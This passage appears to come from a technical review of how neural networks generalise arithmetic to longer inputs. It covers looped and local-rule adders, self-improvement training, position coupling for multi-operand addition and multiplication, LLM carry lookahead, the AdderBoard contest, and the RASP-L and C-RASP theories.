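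The model in Wei (2026), *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, updates all positions at once. Each position holds a symbol, and a small trained rule computes the next symbol from the current one and its neighbours. After every update, the program keeps only the most likely symbol at each position, so small numerical errors can't build up. It stops when an update changes nothing. Wei acknowledges that the design is close to the Neural GPU, but the Neural GPU had to learn its update rule from questions and answers.

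A network with 99 parameters, trained for 24 seconds on 16-bit sums, added million-bit numbers without error. Wei's test, unlike the others in this group, included the longest possible carry, which comes from adding 1 to a string of ones. The table shows how many updates the network needed.

| Bits per operand | Random sum | Carry through every column |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
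| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

Long carries are so rare in random sums that the number of updates barely grows with length. A loop like the one Fan and colleagues wrote by hand would therefore usually finish a random 30-bit sum in far fewer than 30 passes. Tests on random sums show whether a looped transformer stays accurate on longer inputs, but they hardly test whether it can use more passes to carry further.

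Wei argues that transformers fail at long addition because attention lets distant positions interact directly. Wei also claims that improved transformers have reached only two to three times the training length, but Cho and colleagues had already used column labels to extend transformers from 10 digits to 70. Wei trained the local rule one update at a time, with the correct next symbol for every position, so the million-bit result does not show that a network can find such a rule by itself. Wei concedes that this training required a source of perfect answers about single steps. It left little to learn, because binary addition has only eight combinations of two bits and an incoming carry.

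The next table compares the step-by-step methods by what their training data contained and what ordinary code or the fixed design did for the network.

| | Shown in training | Done outside the learned part | Longest in training | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Every step, including carries | Almost nothing | 50 digits | 100 digits |
| Malach and colleagues | Every step and pointer command | Stores the text, moves the pointers | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
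| Papazov and colleagues | Every symbol and move, but not the memory | Stores the grid | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Patriota | The result of each column | Chooses the digits, passes on results, assembles the answer | 2 digits | 300,000 digits |
| Wei | The next symbol at every position | Repeats the rule everywhere, rounds, decides when to stop | 16 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The two methods tested on the longest inputs are the ones in which the network does the least. A network that only has to learn a short table of cases can be perfectly accurate at any length, because the surrounding code is always correct.

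### Training on the model's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, kept the ordinary transformer and changed where its training data came from. A model trained on sums of up to *n* digits can often do sums of *n* + 1 digits fairly well. They used these answers, right or wrong, to train it further:

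1. Train a model on 2 million sums of 1 to 16 digits with correct answers, all written units first.
2. Generate 50,000 sums that are one digit longer, and have the model answer them.
3. Add these sums and answers to the training data, and train for another 1,500 steps. Half of the examples come from the newest batch.
4. Go back to step 2 with sums that are one digit longer again.

The model had 14 million parameters, no position encoding and no column labels. After enough rounds it added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though nobody had given it a correct answer to any sum of more than 16 digits.

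With the leading digit first, the same procedure collapsed after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Wrong answers in each batch make the model slightly worse, so the next batch contains more of them. Larger batches don't necessarily help. When a starting model got fewer than 98% of 11-digit sums right, training it on more of its own answers lowered its accuracy further.

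They therefore filtered out some of the wrong answers without knowing the right ones. The simplest filter uses length, because a model often drops digits when it attempts sums that are too long for it. Two 11-digit numbers add up to a number with 11 or 12 digits, so an 8-digit answer must be wrong. The filter discards any answer that is shorter than the longest in the batch by more than a set margin, which was 2 for addition. The model started with numbers of 1 to 10 digits, and after 60 rounds with this filter it got more than 98% of sums right up to 70 digits, with numbers written leading digit first. In 2023, Zhang and Parkes had used a related approach to get from 6 digits to 24, but their model first wrote out its steps and then learned to answer without them.

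The length filter misses answers that have the right length but a wrong digit. For harder tasks, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. Models that make unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers kept were right.

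Some errors always remain in the self-made training data, and the models memorised them. Lee and colleagues rechecked the wrong answers in a batch of 19-digit sums and found that later versions of the model were even less likely to correct them. This did little harm as long as the errors were a small minority, because the model treated them as exceptions and still did well on new sums. Answers with dropped digits or digits off by one, the kinds of mistake these models really make, did more damage than random numbers. The models also tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5.

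With each round, the model became accurate further beyond its latest training length, so Lee and colleagues could add several digits per round and reach long sums much sooner. In that experiment, though, they used the model's true accuracy to decide how far each round could go, which still required knowing the correct answers. Pretrained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters progressed to longer sums faster than the small model did.

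This method gives the model less of the addition procedure than any of the step-by-step methods do. Experimenters choose the questions and order them by difficulty, and the length filter relies on longer sums having longer answers, but no one shows the model a carry, a column or a correct long answer. By the last round, however, the model has trained on sums of nearly 100 digits, so going from 16 digits to 100 is not length generalisation in the usual sense. Each round tests only whether the model can manage slightly longer sums than before.

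Rare errors can survive this process. Suppose the first model handles carries through five columns but not six. Its answers to the few sums with longer carries will be wrong but have the right length. If models with the same weakness agree on these answers, neither filter will remove them. A batch of 50,000 random 50-digit sums contains only about one carry through six or more columns, too few for the errors to compound from round to round. The model could therefore reach 100 digits with almost perfect scores on random sums while still failing on the same carries as at the start.

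## More operands, and multiplication

With more operands, the rule for adding each column must cover more cases. A model trained only on pairs of numbers has no examples of a column total above 19, including the carry, but three numbers can produce a total of 29. In 2023, Jelassi and colleagues listed as an open question whether a model trained to add *k* numbers could add *k* + 1.

### How large the carry can get

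In a sum of *m* operands, the carry leaving any column is at most *m* − 1. No carry enters the units column, and if the carry entering a column is at most *m* − 1, the column total is at most 9*m* + (*m* − 1) = 10*m* − 1, so the carry leaving it is also at most *m* − 1. Operands made up of nines reach this bound if they are long enough. Ten operands reach it in the units column, which totals 90 and carries 9. Eleven operands reach it in the second column, because the units column totals 99 and carries 9, and the next totals 99 + 9 = 108 and carries 10.

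Sums of many random numbers rarely come near this bound. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) builds on John Holte's work to describe how often each carry occurs when the digits are random. As the operands get longer, the average carry approaches (*m* − 1)/2, and the chance of the largest possible carry approaches 1/*m*!. Neither limit depends on the number base.

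| Operands | Largest column total | Largest carry | Average carry | Chance of the largest carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 29 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 39 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 24 |
| 10 | 99 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 30 | 299 | 29 | 14.5 | 1 in 2.7 × 10^32 |

Training on up to ten operands therefore includes no carry larger than 9, and 9 itself is rare. In a sum of 30 long random numbers, fewer than one carry in a thousand is 9 or less, so almost every column involves a carry that was absent from training. With 11 operands, however, the only new carry is 10, which occurs in about one column in 40 million. A model that fails as soon as it gets an eleventh operand must therefore be failing for some reason other than unfamiliar carries.

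One likely reason is that the model has to combine more digits at once. Cho and colleagues examined a transformer that wrote totals without intermediate steps. When it added 11 numbers, it spread its attention for each answer digit over 11 earlier tokens. Learning to combine ten digits may not teach a model to combine eleven.

### Running totals for 57 + 48 + 96

Added directly, 57 + 48 + 96 has a units column of 7 + 8 + 6 = 21, so write 1 and carry 2. The tens column is 5 + 4 + 9 + 2 = 20, so write 0 and carry 2 again, which gives 201. The running-sum scratchpad, 000→750→501→102, splits this into three small sums:

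1. 0 + 57 = 57 has no carries. The model writes 750.
2. For 57 + 48, 7 + 8 = 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. Then 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1, which becomes the last digit. It has written 501.
3. For 105 + 96, 5 + 6 = 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. Then 0 + 9 + 1 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1, and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. It has written 102.

Each step adds two numbers, so the model never combines more than two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and the 200 cases are enough for any number of operands. But the model has to find the right operand for each step and the right digit within that operand.

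Cho and colleagues help with both by giving every token two labels. The first extends position coupling, so digits with the same place value share a label across all the numbers. The second shows which number a digit belongs to. The model learns a separate set of vectors for each kind of label and adds the token's two label vectors to its own vector.

| Number as written | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
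|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place labels | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
| Number label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last total has the number label 4, and the two numbers it depends on, 096 and 501, both have the label 3. Every running total is likewise labelled one higher than the two numbers it depends on. Within a total, the place labels mark the column, as they do in a sum of two numbers.

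### From 10 operands of 10 digits to 30 of 30

Cho and colleagues trained a transformer with 63 million parameters, six layers and eight attention heads per layer. Its 500,000 training problems had 2 to 10 operands of 1 to 10 digits. The operands varied in length in half of the problems and were equally long in the other half. The starting labels were random, as in basic position coupling.

The best-known result is a median accuracy, over six runs, of at least 90% on every combination tested, up to 30 operands of 30 digits. It comes from a smaller version of the model, with two layers and two heads per layer. The 63-million-parameter model's lowest median was 67.8%.

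The model needed both the scratchpad and the labels. Without the scratchpad, accuracy outside the training range was close to zero, even with place labels. Cho and colleagues also tested models with the scratchpad but no labels, using either FIRE or no position encoding. Both kinds of model barely managed 13 operands of 12 digits and failed completely at 13 operands of 13 digits. On the parity task, both kinds reached about 35 bits with the scratchpad, and adding coupled labels raised this to 100.

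The range of problem sizes in training mattered more than the number of problems. Models trained on up to 13 operands of 13 digits extrapolated further than those trained on up to 7 operands of 7 digits, but increasing the training set from 20,000 problems to 10 million made no significant difference. Zero-padding helped, but models trained without it still handled extra operands and kept reasonable accuracy below 25 digits.

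Long carries are also rare with many operands. In a thousand random problems with thirty 30-digit operands, only about three carries travel through five or more further columns.

### What the one-layer theorem assumes

Cho and colleagues also proved that a very small transformer can carry out the whole procedure. For any *m* and *n*, there is a transformer with one layer and four attention heads that correctly adds up to *m* operands of up to *n* digits. The vector for each token needs a length of only

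*d* = O(log₂(*m* + 1) + log₂(*n* + 1)),

which means that *d* has to grow no faster than this sum of logarithms. A modest increase in vector length is therefore enough for far more operands and far longer ones.

The proof constructs the four heads by hand. One adds the two digits while ignoring carries, and another detects whether a carry has arrived. The other two determine when to write an arrow and when to stop. The theorem assumes zero-padded numbers, running totals written with the units digit first, and both kinds of label. It also leaves out the normalisation layers that real transformers use to keep their vectors at a stable size.

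The theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. In the experiments, one-layer models with four heads did well, while those with two heads handled more operands but failed as soon as the operands got longer. Accuracy was also much lower in the models with the shortest vectors. Cho and colleagues think that longer vectors make training easier even when shorter ones could represent the solution. In a trained one-layer model, most heads attended to one token in the question and one in the running totals, much as in the construction.

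### Language models that look one column ahead

A language model that answers without writing out steps normally starts with the leading digit, so it must anticipate the carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested this by having three small models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, add three-digit numbers. Without a worked example in the prompt, the models got 93% to 99% of two-number sums right, 38% to 60% of four-number sums, and 2% to 11% of six-number sums.

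Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry regardless of the units, and the answer must start with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so the answer is 402, but a model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

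With more operands, it is more common that a column's carry can't be determined from its own digits alone. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the tens column carries 2 if the units column carries 0 or 1, and 3 if the units column carries 2 or 3. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the first digit of the answer could be 8 or 9. The units digits add up to 21 and carry 2, which brings the tens column to 30 and makes the answer 901.

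With random digits, the tens column leaves a model with this choice in 10% of two-operand sums and 30% of four-operand sums. A model that guesses in those cases will get the digit right 95% of the time with two operands and 85% with four. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4% and 87.8% because they treat every possible total of the digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common total for two random digits. On two-operand sums, Mistral got 94.6% of first digits right and Gemma got 97.1%.

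A more direct test used sets of 100 sums with chosen carries. Both models got at least 99% of first digits right when the tens column settled the matter. When the tens digits added up to 9, the results were worse:

| | A carry arrives from the units | No carry arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma | 81% | 86% |

These are the hard cases, but the models did better than the one-column rule predicts. A model that ignored the units digits could not distinguish the two kinds of sum, so its accuracy would average about 50% across them. Mistral and Gemma must have been using some information from the units column, even though Baeumel and colleagues could rarely read the units digit of the answer from the models' internal states at that point.

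Limited lookahead also cannot explain most of the decline in accuracy as operands are added. The units digit of a total depends only on the units digits of the operands, so predicting it requires no lookahead. Yet with four operands, Mistral got it right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%. These models evidently had trouble adding four digits in a column, as well as anticipating the carry.

Llama-3 writes up to three digits as one token, and it got all the hard three-digit sums right. But a similar weakness appeared on six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. Accuracy fell sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, in which a carry starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds into the first token. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

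### Why multiplication is harder

In a product, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. Number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at 0, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits. The product's digit *c*ₖ and the carry *r*ₖ are then

*s*ₖ = the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*
*c*ₖ = (*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) mod 10
*r*ₖ = ⌊(*s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

For 37 × 925, the units column is 7 × 5 = 35, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 3. The tens column is 7 × 2 + 3 × 5 + 3 = 32, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 3. The hundreds column is 7 × 9 + 3 × 2 + 3 = 72, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 7. The thousands column is 3 × 9 + 7 = 34, and the answer is 34225.

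Multiplying two four-digit numbers puts up to four digit products in a column, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers puts up to 20. Lengthening both operands therefore makes the rule for each column larger, as extra operands do in addition. If one operand stays at three digits, no column has more than three products and the carry never exceeds 26, since 3 × 81 + 26 = 269. Many experiments keep one operand short in this way, which makes them a much easier test of length generalisation.

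Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. Accuracy was at least 98.9% on five-digit numbers but 0% on six-digit ones, even with the relative position encodings that had let models add numbers three times as long as those in training. The best models got 12% of six-digit problems right when the second operand had only one digit and 17% when it had two, but they got no seven-digit problems right in either case.

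The models did much better when they had to give only the last two digits of the product. Those digits depend only on the last two digits of each operand, so longer operands require no more calculation. With one relative encoding, the models were perfect on 35-digit operands.

### Adding a few long products to the training set

Jelassi and colleagues' remedy, train set priming, mixes a few long problems into the training data from the start. When they added 50 products of a 35-digit and a three-digit number to about 5,000 short ones, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on both lengths. For six-digit numbers, ten long examples were enough. The usual alternative, further training on long problems after the short ones, took about 1,000 examples and caused the model to lose its ability to multiply five-digit numbers.

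Fifty examples are far too few to teach 35-digit multiplication from scratch, so the models must have reused something from the short problems. But they did not learn a rule that worked at every length. A model primed with 35-digit numbers could multiply 35-digit numbers but not numbers of intermediate length. Priming with even lengths worked only for even lengths. To exceed 95% accuracy at all lengths from 6 to 35 digits, Jelassi and colleagues had to include priming examples of each length, 500 in all.

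Models with column labels generalize better to longer multiplications when one operand stays short. Cho and colleagues had earlier trained models with coupled positions to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by two-digit numbers, and these models generalized to at least 100 digits. When both operands could grow, McLeish and colleagues' labels gave near-perfect accuracy within the training range but almost none beyond it.

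### Products of two long numbers

For two growing operands, Cho and colleagues combined the running-sum scratchpad with the schoolbook method. The model first multiplies the whole first number by each digit of the second, and then adds the results. For 37 × 925, it writes

581+470+333=58100→52900→52243

with every number units first. The first part contains 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 074 and 37 × 9 = 333. The second contains the running totals 185, 185 + 740 = 925 and 925 + 33,300 = 34,225. Multiplying by a single digit never produces a carry above 8, and adding two numbers never produces one above 1, so the rule for each step no longer depends on the length of the operands. A third set of labels handles the shift of each partial product to the left.

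The training operands had up to 10 digits each. Median accuracy over four runs was at least 78.55% on products of up to 20 by 15 digits, which require the model to write about 870 tokens correctly. With the same scratchpad, models using FIRE or no position encoding generalized only to about 12 by 12 digits. Without the scratchpad, none of the models learned even the full training range. McLeish and colleagues' success within that range remains unexplained, though Cho and colleagues suspect differences in how the two teams programmed attention.

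Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition to design the steps and labels, and that they have no method for tasks whose structure is unknown.

Networks that learn from recordings of every step have extended multiplication much further. Papazov and colleagues reported in November 2026 that they had trained grid controllers on operands of at most five digits, and several runs multiplied 1,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. The binary versions needed only 100 to 300 demonstrations. Success depended on the training schedule, and further training did not always help. The team also constructed faulty controllers that fit the demonstrations, so the successful runs' learning of a rule that works on longer numbers cannot be explained by the training data alone. Malach and colleagues' pointer-using Mamba models gave steadier results beyond the training range when the longest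 first operand in training rose from 5 digits to 20.

### Why ordinary training fails at four digits

Transformers can have trouble with multiplication even when the test problems are no longer than the training problems. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with every number written units digit first. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but no more than about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

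The models quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit. They never learned the four digits in between, which depend on the most products. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of an operand at a time, some changes that should have affected these middle digits barely affected the model's predictions. The model had learned a partial solution that did not use all the relevant digits, and further training did not correct this.

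The same two-layer design reached 100% with a different training method, implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the partial products and running totals between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the program removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until the model had to answer directly. The network was therefore already large enough for the task, and the earlier problem was in how it learned.

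In the successful model, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer collected the results needed for each answer digit. To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another model without any written steps. They required two of its attention heads to predict each column total, *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁, as well as the digit itself. Accuracy rose to 99%. This supports their view that the ordinary model had not learned to gather the products for each column, though the column totals also gave the new model information that only someone who knows the method could supply.

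These results are all for four-digit operands, so they do not show whether either successful model would work on five-digit ones. Transformers with more ordinary training can also sometimes learn direct multiplication. Bai and colleagues cite a language model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after further training on multiplication. Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by combining several changes to the model and its training.

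### Whether the difficulty comes from the layout

Bai and colleagues describe the problem as one of long-range dependency, because a digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the dependency comes from the layout and the network, and that multiplication does not require it. In schoolbook multiplication on paper, each step uses only neighbouring digits.

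Wei's network uses a grid of binary numbers. The cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product of the bits *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ. At every step, each value outside the left-hand column moves one row down and one column left, so the products that belong to the same place in the answer end up in the same cell of that column. Each cell in that column keeps its remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the cell below.

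For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four ones. After one step, the left-hand column contains 1, 2, 1, 0 from top to bottom. The 2 becomes 0 and passes 1 down, which gives 1, 0, 2, 0. The next step gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

A network with 321 parameters learned this update from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers (about 1,230 decimal digits) without error in 50 random tests. All ten training runs with this network size succeeded. The number of steps grew in proportion to the length, reaching 4,106 for the longest numbers.

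The layout alone was not enough. Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, including three transformers and a version of Mamba. All of them learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid. The successful network's rule uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours, so it is the same on a grid of any size.

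The result is good evidence that multiplication can be done entirely in small local steps, but much weaker evidence that a network can discover those steps. Ordinary code multiplies every pair of bits before the network starts, and the training data contain the correct next state of the whole grid. The network has to learn something closer to multi-operand addition, with the numbers already lined up.

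Wei also disagrees with Bai and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Information still has to cross the grid in Wei's method, but it moves one cell at a time, which Wei does not count as a long-range dependency. Wei accepts that the dependency is real for a transformer with a fixed number of layers that reads the two numbers as a string, which is the case Bai and colleagues studied. The grid has about 2*n*² cells for *n*-bit numbers and needs about *n* steps, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. Wei has tested it only in binary. In decimal, a cell could start with any product of two digits, up to 81, and the network would have to learn a much larger carry rule.

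## Mathematical results and hand-built adders

A network can fail on long sums because no setting of its parameters would add them correctly, because training does not find a suitable setting, or because the short training sums are consistent with more than one way of handling longer ones. Tests of trained models rarely distinguish these causes. Hand-built adders show what a transformer can represent, and comparing them with trained ones gives some idea of what training finds. A mathematical proof is needed to show whether short examples can guarantee success at every length.

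### An addition program compiled into a transformer

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer parameters without training. An ALTA program lists the values each token stores, the other tokens that token can read through attention, and the rules for updating its values. The compiled network is a looped transformer that applies the rules once per pass.

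Their addition program uses three pointers, which are marks stored at particular tokens. Two of them mark the digits to add next, and the other marks the place for the next digit of the answer. For 34 + 56, the program works like this:

1. The pointers start at the 4, the 6 and the units place of the answer.
2. Attention fetches the two marked digits. 4 + 6 = 10, so the network writes 0 and stores a carry of 1.
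3. Every pointer moves one place to the left. The marked digits are now 3 and 5, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the network writes 9 and stores a carry of 0.
4. No digits remain, so the network writes the last carry in front of the answer and stops.

To move a pointer, each token copies the mark from its right-hand neighbour. The network finds digits by their marks, however far away they are, so the only distance it uses is one place. Longer sums therefore require no unfamiliar distances or position labels.

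The compiled network has six attention heads and 884 update rules, and it needs *N* + 2 layers to add numbers of up to *N* digits. Shaw and colleagues ran it on samples of sums with 1 to 50 digits and found no errors. This mainly checks the compiler, since the program is correct by design. Because the number of layers has to grow with the number of digits, a transformer with 12 layers could run this program only up to ten digits. Cho and colleagues' one-layer construction for many operands avoids this limit because it runs its layer again for every token it generates.

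Shaw and colleagues removed every rule from the program that never applied in sums of up to three digits, and the remaining program still added numbers of any length. Short sums therefore use every rule the program needs. Shaw and colleagues also proved that, for networks that learn from a program's intermediate states, the compiled parameters are a local optimum if the training examples exercise every part of the rules. Slightly changing any one of these parameters makes the fit worse, but training that starts from random parameters may not reach them.

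### Ten-digit addition with ten parameters

Entrants in AdderBoard, a 2026 contest run by Papailiopoulos, try to make the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random sums. The contest ranks hand-coded and trained networks separately. The network must generate its answer one token at a time, and the code that runs it must work equally well for other tasks. These rules exclude scripts like Patriota's, which chose the digits and passed on each result.

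The smallest hand-coded entry in the April 2026 table has ten parameters and got every test sum right. Another entry with a perfect score has 20 parameters, one layer, one attention head and vectors of two numbers. Its listed parts are a RoPE encoding that repeats every 19 tokens, a small network with two hinges, and a quadratic code for the digits. Parts like these are enough to line up digits, detect carries and choose an answer.

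If the RoPE rotation returns to its starting angle after 19 tokens, two tokens 19 places apart get the same attention score. A single head can therefore pick out both digits of a column if the layout puts matching digits 19 places apart. Because the scores depend only on distance, the head moves one column each time the network writes a digit.

To detect a carry, take the column total *s*, including any incoming carry. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts a hinge in its graph. With two such units,

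ReLU(*s* − 9) − ReLU(*s* − 10)

is 0 when *s* is 9 or less and 1 when *s* is 10 or more, so it equals the outgoing carry. Subtracting ten times this value from *s* leaves the digit to write, *t*.

The network must then give *t* the highest score of the ten digits. Suppose each digit *d* gets the score 2*td* − *d*². This equals *t*² − (*t* − *d*)², so it is highest when *d* = *t*. Given *t*, two numbers per digit, *d* and *d*², are enough to calculate the score.

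A 36-parameter entry weights digits by place value, using ALiBi with a penalty of log 10 per place. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each step back divides a digit's weight by ten. Such weights make it possible to find a carry without going column by column. In 2748 + 5253, for example, a carry reaches the thousands column because 0.748 + 0.253 is at least 1.

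Both methods have limits on length. The matching digits of 20-digit operands are at least 20 places apart, so a rotation that repeats every 19 tokens cannot line them up. With place-value weights, a ten-digit sum requires distinguishing 0.9999999999 from 1, and each extra digit requires more precision. The 36-parameter entry uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 digits.

AdderBoard does not test length generalisation, because it stops at ten digits and contestants can train on sums of that size. Its random sums rarely contain long carry chains, but the contest's checking program also runs ten special cases, which include the longest possible chains.

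### The gap between hand-coded and trained adders

The smallest trained model in the April table has 62 parameters, about six times as many as the smallest hand-coded one. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), co-written with Anthropic's AI model, reports a trained network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right, including the special cases.

The gap in parameter count between trained and hand-coded adders roughly indicates how much harder it is to find an adder by training than to write one down, but it also depends on how hard contestants have tried. Zarechnev and Claude compared their network with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and described the gap as closing, but the ten-parameter hand-coded entry has since widened it.

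The contest also doesn't count fixed position encodings as parameters. In MicroAdder, digits in the same column of the operands and the answer share a position vector, much as in position coupling. The designers chose these vectors by hand, so the network did not have to learn which digits line up.

Training such a small network was unreliable at first. A typical run soon got 50% to 70% of digits right but almost no complete answers. In successful runs, accuracy on complete answers then jumped from zero to over 90% within a few thousand training steps. With 75 parameters, only about one seed in ten succeeded.

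Zarechnev and Claude attribute much of this to the rarity of long carries. Their early training data included extra carry-heavy sums, but the program removed them whenever the network got more than 90% of digits right. Accuracy then fell, the program put the sums back, and the cycle repeated. They raised the setting for carry-heavy sums from 0.3 to 0.8 and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. A 74-parameter network then succeeded with all three seeds.

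At the earlier success rate of one in ten, three successes in a row would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the new schedule almost certainly helped. It may not work every time, since a method that worked half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. For the 57-parameter network, only one seed is listed as known to work.

The effect of a design choice also depended on the network's size. Sharing one set of normalisation parameters across the network failed at 170 parameters but worked at 74. Zarechnev and Claude therefore had to retest each idea whenever they made the network smaller. They could not tell from the existence of a small adder which design training could find.

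Shaw and colleagues tested the difference between what exists and what training finds more directly, using parity. They wrote two programs for it:

- One passes a running parity bit from each token to the next. It has seven rules and works at any length, but needs about as many layers as there are bits.
- The other counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the total is even. The version that fits strings of up to 20 bits has 31 rules, and fails on strings with more than 20 ones.

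Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 bits, giving only the questions and answers. Some of the transformers had 40 layers, enough to run the seven-rule program on every test string of up to 40 bits. All the transformers scored about 50% on strings with more than 20 ones, the same as guessing. Those with relative positions behaved much like the counting program. When the researchers instead trained part of a network on the intermediate states of the seven-rule program, it scored 100%.

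Training therefore favoured the method with fewer layers, even though it had more rules. Carrying also passes one bit along the string, so a network that must produce a whole sum at once may have the same problem.

### The RASP-L conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, by Hattie Zhou and colleagues, proposes a way to predict which tasks transformers will learn to do at every length. It uses RASP, a loop-free programming language designed to match transformers. Each line of a RASP program corresponds to at most one layer. RASP-L is a restricted version meant to contain only operations that transformers learn easily. Its programs can compare token positions or step from one to the next, but cannot do other arithmetic with them.

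According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can compute the right next token at every length.
- A RASP-L program can express this computation.
- The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

Plain addition doesn't have a simple RASP-L program. The positions of matching digits depend on the length of the operands, so finding them requires position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. Writing the leading digit first also means the program must handle all the carries at once. Hattie Zhou and colleagues trained 20 models at each of several lengths up to 45 digits, and all scored about 0% on longer sums.

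With index hints, a model can search for a matching marker instead of calculating positions, and RASP-L can express that search easily. Reversing the output makes each carry depend only on the column just finished. With both changes, addition has a short RASP-L program, so the conjecture predicts that models trained on it will generalize to longer numbers.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction by training models on random sums and testing them on 50-digit sums with a carry running through every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. When the models had index hints and wrote the answer in reverse, most runs were perfect once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. When they had the hints but wrote the answer in the usual order, they generalized to random 50-digit sums but not to those with long carries.

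This is better evidence of a general carry rule than a high score on random sums, because no training sum was long enough to contain such a carry chain. The reversed models also did well on random 50-digit sums. Each of these sums has about five columns whose digits add up to nine, and only about half of those columns receive a carry, so the models cannot have done well by always carrying out of them. However, the test sums were only slightly longer than the training sums.

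Addition in reading order has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one, because it has to check all the lower columns before it writes the first digit. A shorter program that checks only a few columns gets nearly all random sums right, so random training sums do not meet the condition on variety. Hattie Zhou and colleagues instead chose the length of the carry chain first, with every length equally likely, and then a random sum with a chain of that length. Models trained on these sums generalized to longer numbers in reading order too, even with the longest carries. As with MicroAdder, adding long carries to the training data made a large difference.

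The conjecture has been useful for designing experiments, but it is hard to refute. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible in general, so a supporter can blame almost any failure on a lack of variety in the training data. Hattie Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the conjecture does not predict how far beyond its training lengths a model will generalize. The parity results of Shaw and colleagues give another reason for caution, because the program that training seemed to favour depends on how one measures simplicity.

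### C-RASP and where addition falls

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), by Huang, Yang and colleagues, proves a version of this idea. It uses C-RASP, a language whose programs can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add or compare counts, and use the results in further counts. Such a program can check, for example, whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealised learner trained on long enough strings will also succeed on longer ones.

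*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that fits all its training data perfectly and prefers simple transformers, in which equal distances between positions affect attention in the same way anywhere in the input. Real training guarantees none of these properties, but the theory has still predicted experiments well. Transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks inside C-RASP and to fail on tasks outside it.

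Adding two counts is a basic operation in C-RASP, but adding numbers digit by digit is a different task. In its plain layout, it includes copying arbitrary strings, which Kraus and colleagues identify as a barrier. Any number plus zero is the number itself, so a model that can add at every length can also copy at every length. Repeated symbols make copying hard, and long numbers inevitably repeat digits. The models of Hattie Zhou and colleagues could copy longer strings when every symbol was different, but failed completely on strings made of only two symbols.

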